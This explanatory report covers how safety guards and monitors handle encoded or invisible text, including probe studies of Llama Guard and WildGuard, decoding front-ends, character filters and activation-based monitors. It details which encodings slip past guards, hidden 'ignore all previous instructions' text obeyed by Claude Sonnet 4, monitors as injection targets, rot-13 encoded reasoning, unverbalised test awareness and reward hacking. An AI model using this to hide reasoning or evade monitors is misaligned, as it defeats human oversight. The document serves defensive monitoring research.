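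To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They trained it to separate harmful from benign requests in plain English, then applied it to the encoded versions without further training. If the probe could still separate harmful from benign, the harmful content was probably present in the guard's activations. They compared the probe's result with the guard's verdict on the same request.

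#### How prompt length misled the probe

In an ordinary significance test, the probe scored above chance on 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard, but it could have done so by responding to length, without any access to the meaning. The harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the benign ones 74, and encoding a text usually preserves such differences.

The researchers controlled for request length by shuffling the "harmful" and "benign" labels only among requests of similar length. This kept the link between length and harm, so the probe had to predict harm better than length alone could. Only 6 encodings passed this test for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard.

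Even these included false positives. On one Caesar cipher, the probe suggested that Llama Guard had recognized 77 of the 100 harmful requests and let them all through. Llama 3.1 8B couldn't decode that cipher at all, so the probe was almost certainly responding to something other than the message. The researchers then kept only the encodings where the probe scored clearly higher than it did on encodings the underlying model couldn't decode, which left four for each guard.

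The researchers also tested the probe on requests it hadn't seen in plain English, since it might otherwise recognize a familiar request in its encoded form. This removed one more encoding for Llama Guard. They also dropped one for WildGuard, which had blocked more benign requests in plain English than harmful ones in that encoding.

Three encodings that leave the words largely intact remained for each guard: swapping letters for look-alikes, putting invisible characters between letters, and reversing the word order. The researchers call the result for base64, binary and the ciphers "unmeasured". A simple probe like this can miss content that the network stores in a more complicated form, so its failure doesn't prove that the guards read nothing.

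#### Invisible characters

In the text with invisible characters, the visible letters still spell the request, whereas in zero-width binary the whole message is invisible. For both guards, the probe ranked a harmful request above a benign one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so some of the content was recoverable.

Llama Guard let through 17 of the 100 harmful requests, and WildGuard 29. The probe detected harmful content in the activations for about 8 of Llama Guard's 17 misses and 7 of WildGuard's 29. Zhang and colleagues treat these as cases in which the guard represented the harmful content but failed to block it.

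The WildGuard figure is weak evidence for that. The researchers set the probe's threshold so that it flags a quarter of benign requests. It would therefore have flagged about 7 of the 29 requests that got past WildGuard, and 4 of the 17 that got past Llama Guard, even if those requests had looked no more harmful than benign ones. It flagged no more than that for WildGuard and about twice as many for Llama Guard. But the Llama Guard count ranged from 2 to 16 depending on how the researchers split the data, so it isn't conclusive either.

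The probe also can't show whether the content affected a guard's verdict. Zhang and colleagues propose removing the relevant pattern from the activations and checking whether the verdict changes.

The two guards also differed on harmful requests written in the wide letters used in East Asian typesetting. Llama Guard blocked 85 of the 100 requests, and WildGuard blocked none. An operator therefore can't assume that a result for one guard will hold for another of similar size.

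### Decoding before classification

*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts a decoding program in front of Llama Guard 3. The program first tries to decode the message as base64. If that fails, it checks whether the text is in Zulu and, if so, translates it. Otherwise, it tries the possible Caesar shifts and uses a language detector to find one whose output looks like English. The guard then classifies the result.

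They tested the system on ten kinds of jailbreak, meaning a prompt that tries to get around a model's safeguards. Llama Guard alone blocked 2.6% of the base64 prompts and 4.8% of the Caesar ones. The full system blocked 98.7% and 84.9%. But it also included a version of the guard that Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned on jailbreaks, so the decoding program doesn't deserve all the credit. These are the results across all ten kinds:

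| Version | Jailbreak prompts blocked |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.65% |
| With the decoding program | 76.23% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.31% |
| With both | 94.05% |

Only three of the ten kinds used base64, a Caesar cipher or Zulu. If the program left the other seven unaffected, it raised the average for these three from 13% to 75%. Llama Guard blocked 82% of the same requests in plain English, so decoding restored most of its normal performance. A decoder can't help a guard catch requests that it would miss in English.

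Fine-tuning had a larger effect, and a more puzzling one. Suppose that it raised the score for the other seven kinds all the way to 100%. To reach 92.31% overall, the guard must still have blocked an average of at least 74% for the three encoded or translated kinds:

(10 × 92.31 − 7 × 100) / 3 ≈ 74

It did this without the decoding program. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have learned to read base64 in 58 minutes of training. It more likely learned to treat base64 as a sign of danger, because the training data contained only jailbreaks, all labeled "unsafe", and no examples of harmless encoded messages.

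Such a guard would block harmless encoded text, such as a birthday greeting, along with encoded threats. Yang and colleagues found that false alarms rose only from 0.13% to 1.12%, but all 2,000 of their safe prompts were in plain English. They acknowledge that they didn't test harmless encoded text or encodings the program doesn't cover, or measure the resources needed to run the decoder.

False-alarm rates also depend on which harmless prompts researchers choose. Llama Guard 3 blocked 0.13% of the everyday instructions in this test, but it blocked 23% of the 100 benign requests that Zhang and colleagues used, which were on the same topics as harmful requests.

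A decoding program can make mistakes. The word "test", for example, is also a valid base64 string, but the three bytes it encodes don't form readable text. The program therefore has to check that its output is plausible. Giving the guard both the original message and the decoded version is also safer, because a wrong conversion then can't hide a harmful request that was in plain English. This doubles the guard's work on those messages and makes false alarms more likely.

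### Removing invisible characters

For hidden text, a filter can often remove the message without decoding it. Graves recommends stripping tag characters and suspicious zero-width sequences before they reach the model. This would have helped both guards that Zhang and colleagues tested, neither of which blocked any of the 100 requests written in tag characters.

Removing every invisible character would damage ordinary writing. Several Indian scripts use zero-width joiners to control how letters combine, and many emoji are simpler emoji linked by joiners. Without its joiner, the emoji for a woman working at a computer becomes a woman followed by a laptop. Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner, which stands for 1 in the binary encoding that Graves tested. The emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales use tag characters.

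Graves therefore suggests filtering the patterns that encodings produce instead of whole categories of characters. Even a short message in zero-width binary needs dozens of invisible characters in a row, which no ordinary text contains. The flags use only a few fixed sequences of tags, so a filter can allow those sequences and remove all other tags. It can also remove joiners between English letters, where they serve no purpose, and keep them in Hindi or Persian.

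The filter has to clean the text for both the model and the monitor. If only the monitor receives the cleaned copy, the hidden message still reaches the model, and the monitor can't find it. Developers should also check the characters directly, because a fall in end-to-end recovery doesn't prove that a message is gone.

Base64 is harder to remove because it has legitimate uses, such as email attachments, images in web pages and security certificates. Deleting it would break these, so a monitor usually has to either decode it or follow a rule for text it can't read.

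### Flagging text that the monitor can't read

One approach is to block any text that looks strange. A perplexity filter does this by measuring how unlikely a text is according to a small language model. In tests by Yang and colleagues, such a filter flagged 28.67% of the jailbreak prompts but also 26.75% of the safe ones, so it was barely better than flagging prompts at random.

This was probably an unfair test. Many of the jailbreaks were in ordinary English, which a perplexity filter isn't meant to catch. The reported false-alarm rate is also odd, because Yang and colleagues say they chose a threshold to keep false alarms on safe prompts within 1%. Still, the filter would have trouble with messages hidden in fluent prose, because such text has low perplexity.

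False alarms become a serious problem when attacks are rare. If 100 out of a million messages were attacks, a monitor with *DecipherGuard*'s overall scores would catch about 94 and block about 11,000 harmless messages. A monitor with the perplexity filter's rates would catch 29 and block more than 260,000 harmless messages.

A guard that can only label text "safe" or "unsafe" has no good label for text it can't read. A third label, "unreadable", would let the system send the message to a decoder or a larger model. If 2% of messages contained such text, the larger model would have to read only those. Those messages would take longer, and the operator would still need a policy for any text that couldn't be decoded.

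A monitor's own report is an unreliable way to identify text it can't read, because models often produce fluent but wrong decodings. When the monitor names a known encoding and gives a plaintext, a program can re-encode the plaintext and compare the result with the original string. If the two don't match, the monitor has misread at least part of the message.

### Giving the monitor tools

A code tool would let a monitor decode text even when its designers hadn't written a decoder for that encoding. The evidence is indirect, because the models Graves tested with Python were answering questions, not monitoring. They rarely acted on invisible messages without a hint, so a monitor would need a standing instruction to look for hidden text.

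A model that decodes a hidden instruction may also follow it, and a monitor is a tempting target for a message telling it to report nothing wrong. When hidden text told Claude Sonnet 4 to ignore all previous instructions, it obeyed 59.6% of the time, compared with 43.7% for a plain request. The forceful messages always came with the full decoding rule, which partly explains the difference, but their wording clearly didn't deter the model.

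A safer design would have a separate program decode the text and pass the result to a guard that can only output a verdict. Instructions in the text could still influence the guard, but this design limits what they can make it do. An agent with tools could handle the few messages the program can't decode, where the extra time and cost are easier to justify.

Graves also recommends flagging a watched model's tool calls when they contain code for decoding invisible characters. This can't catch a model that does the conversion itself, without code, and programmers have legitimate reasons to write such code. But it gives the monitor evidence it can see even if it can't read the encoding.

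### Reading the watched model's activations

A monitor doesn't have to decode a message if it can find the plaintext inside the model that wrote it. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Ching Fang and Samuel Marks tested this with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model they trained to reason in rot-13 and answer in English.

None of the open models tested could reason legibly in rot-13 when prompted, so one was fine-tuned on 85,500 examples of its own English reasoning converted into rot-13. This took about 25 hours on five processors, which shows how quickly a model can get better at writing encoded text while a monitor stays the same.

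The model then answered 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state where the author of Dune was born?" and got 72% right. When the model wrote an enciphered word, the logit lens often showed the English word in earlier layers, most clearly around layer 58 of 80.

The method rebuilt the reasoning from the most likely token at layer 58 for each step, keeping only high-scoring tokens and dropping repeated words. A small Llama model turned the resulting fragments into a readable paragraph, and a larger one graded how closely the paragraph matched the true reasoning. Selecting only the high-scoring tokens clearly improved the grades. The method never used the rot-13 rule, so it might also work on an unknown cipher.

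In a question about the US president in 1905, the fragments correctly included Roosevelt, New York City and Albany, but "1905" had become "190". This would be accurate enough for a monitor that has to recognize a topic, but not for one that has to recover a password.

Fang and Marks also tried a simpler method that doesn't rebuild any text. They recorded the model's activations for a name such as "Sally Ride" and looked for similar activations while it reasoned in rot-13. The similarity peaked when the enciphered text mentioned that person, most strongly around layer 20. A monitor could use this method to check for a short list of dangerous subjects, but its designers would have to choose those subjects in advance.

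The main caveat is that the training may have made decoding easier. The model learned to write a word-for-word translation of its old English reasoning, and the light fine-tuning may have left most of its English processing in place. Fang and Marks expect a private code to be more likely to arise when developers reward a model for correct answers. Such a code could be more complicated than rot-13 and might not correspond to English words.

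The questions were also easy to reconstruct. A Llama model given "Roosevelt", "born" and "capital" can fill in New York and Albany from its own knowledge. The researchers compared the grades with those for reasoning about unrelated questions, which controls for the questions' shared format but not for such guessing. Plans or data new to the rewriting model would be a stricter test.

Some encodings also leave no English in the model's layers. The logit lens would have missed the words that Gemma 2 9B wrote in base64, but an ordinary program could decode them from the output. For that model and encoding, reading the text works better than reading the activations.

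### Activation-based monitors in late 2026

Developers have become more interested in activations because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Better decoding can help a monitor read base64, but it can't recover reasoning that isn't in the text.

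Newer tools improve on the logit lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for finding concepts that a model is ready to express but may never write. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version in *Circuits Updates* that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they present this as a preliminary result.

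In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate activations into sentences. One copy of the monitored model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

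This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true. The two copies, one writing and the other reading, could in principle develop a private code. The descriptions generally read as plausible English and became more informative during training, but a monitor that relied on them would need independent checks.

A probe for one kind of behavior needs less compute because it doesn't have to produce any text. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect in real time when a model is exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. Goodfire sells tools for inspecting models, and its result is about cheating, not encoded messages. Zhang and colleagues cite Youstra and colleagues (2025), who trained probes to detect enciphered content in data that customers submit for fine-tuning.

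All these methods require access to the watched model's internals. A company that uses a model through the developer's interface usually sees only text, so it still depends on decoding programs and guards. Even developers have limited evidence about how far to trust the newer methods. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

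Probes for encoded text need the same controls that Zhang and colleagues used. A developer who relied on the ordinary significance test would have concluded that Llama Guard's activations revealed harmful content in 17 encodings, when the evidence supported only three. The test set for such a monitor should therefore include harmless messages in every encoding, matched in length and topic to the harmful ones.
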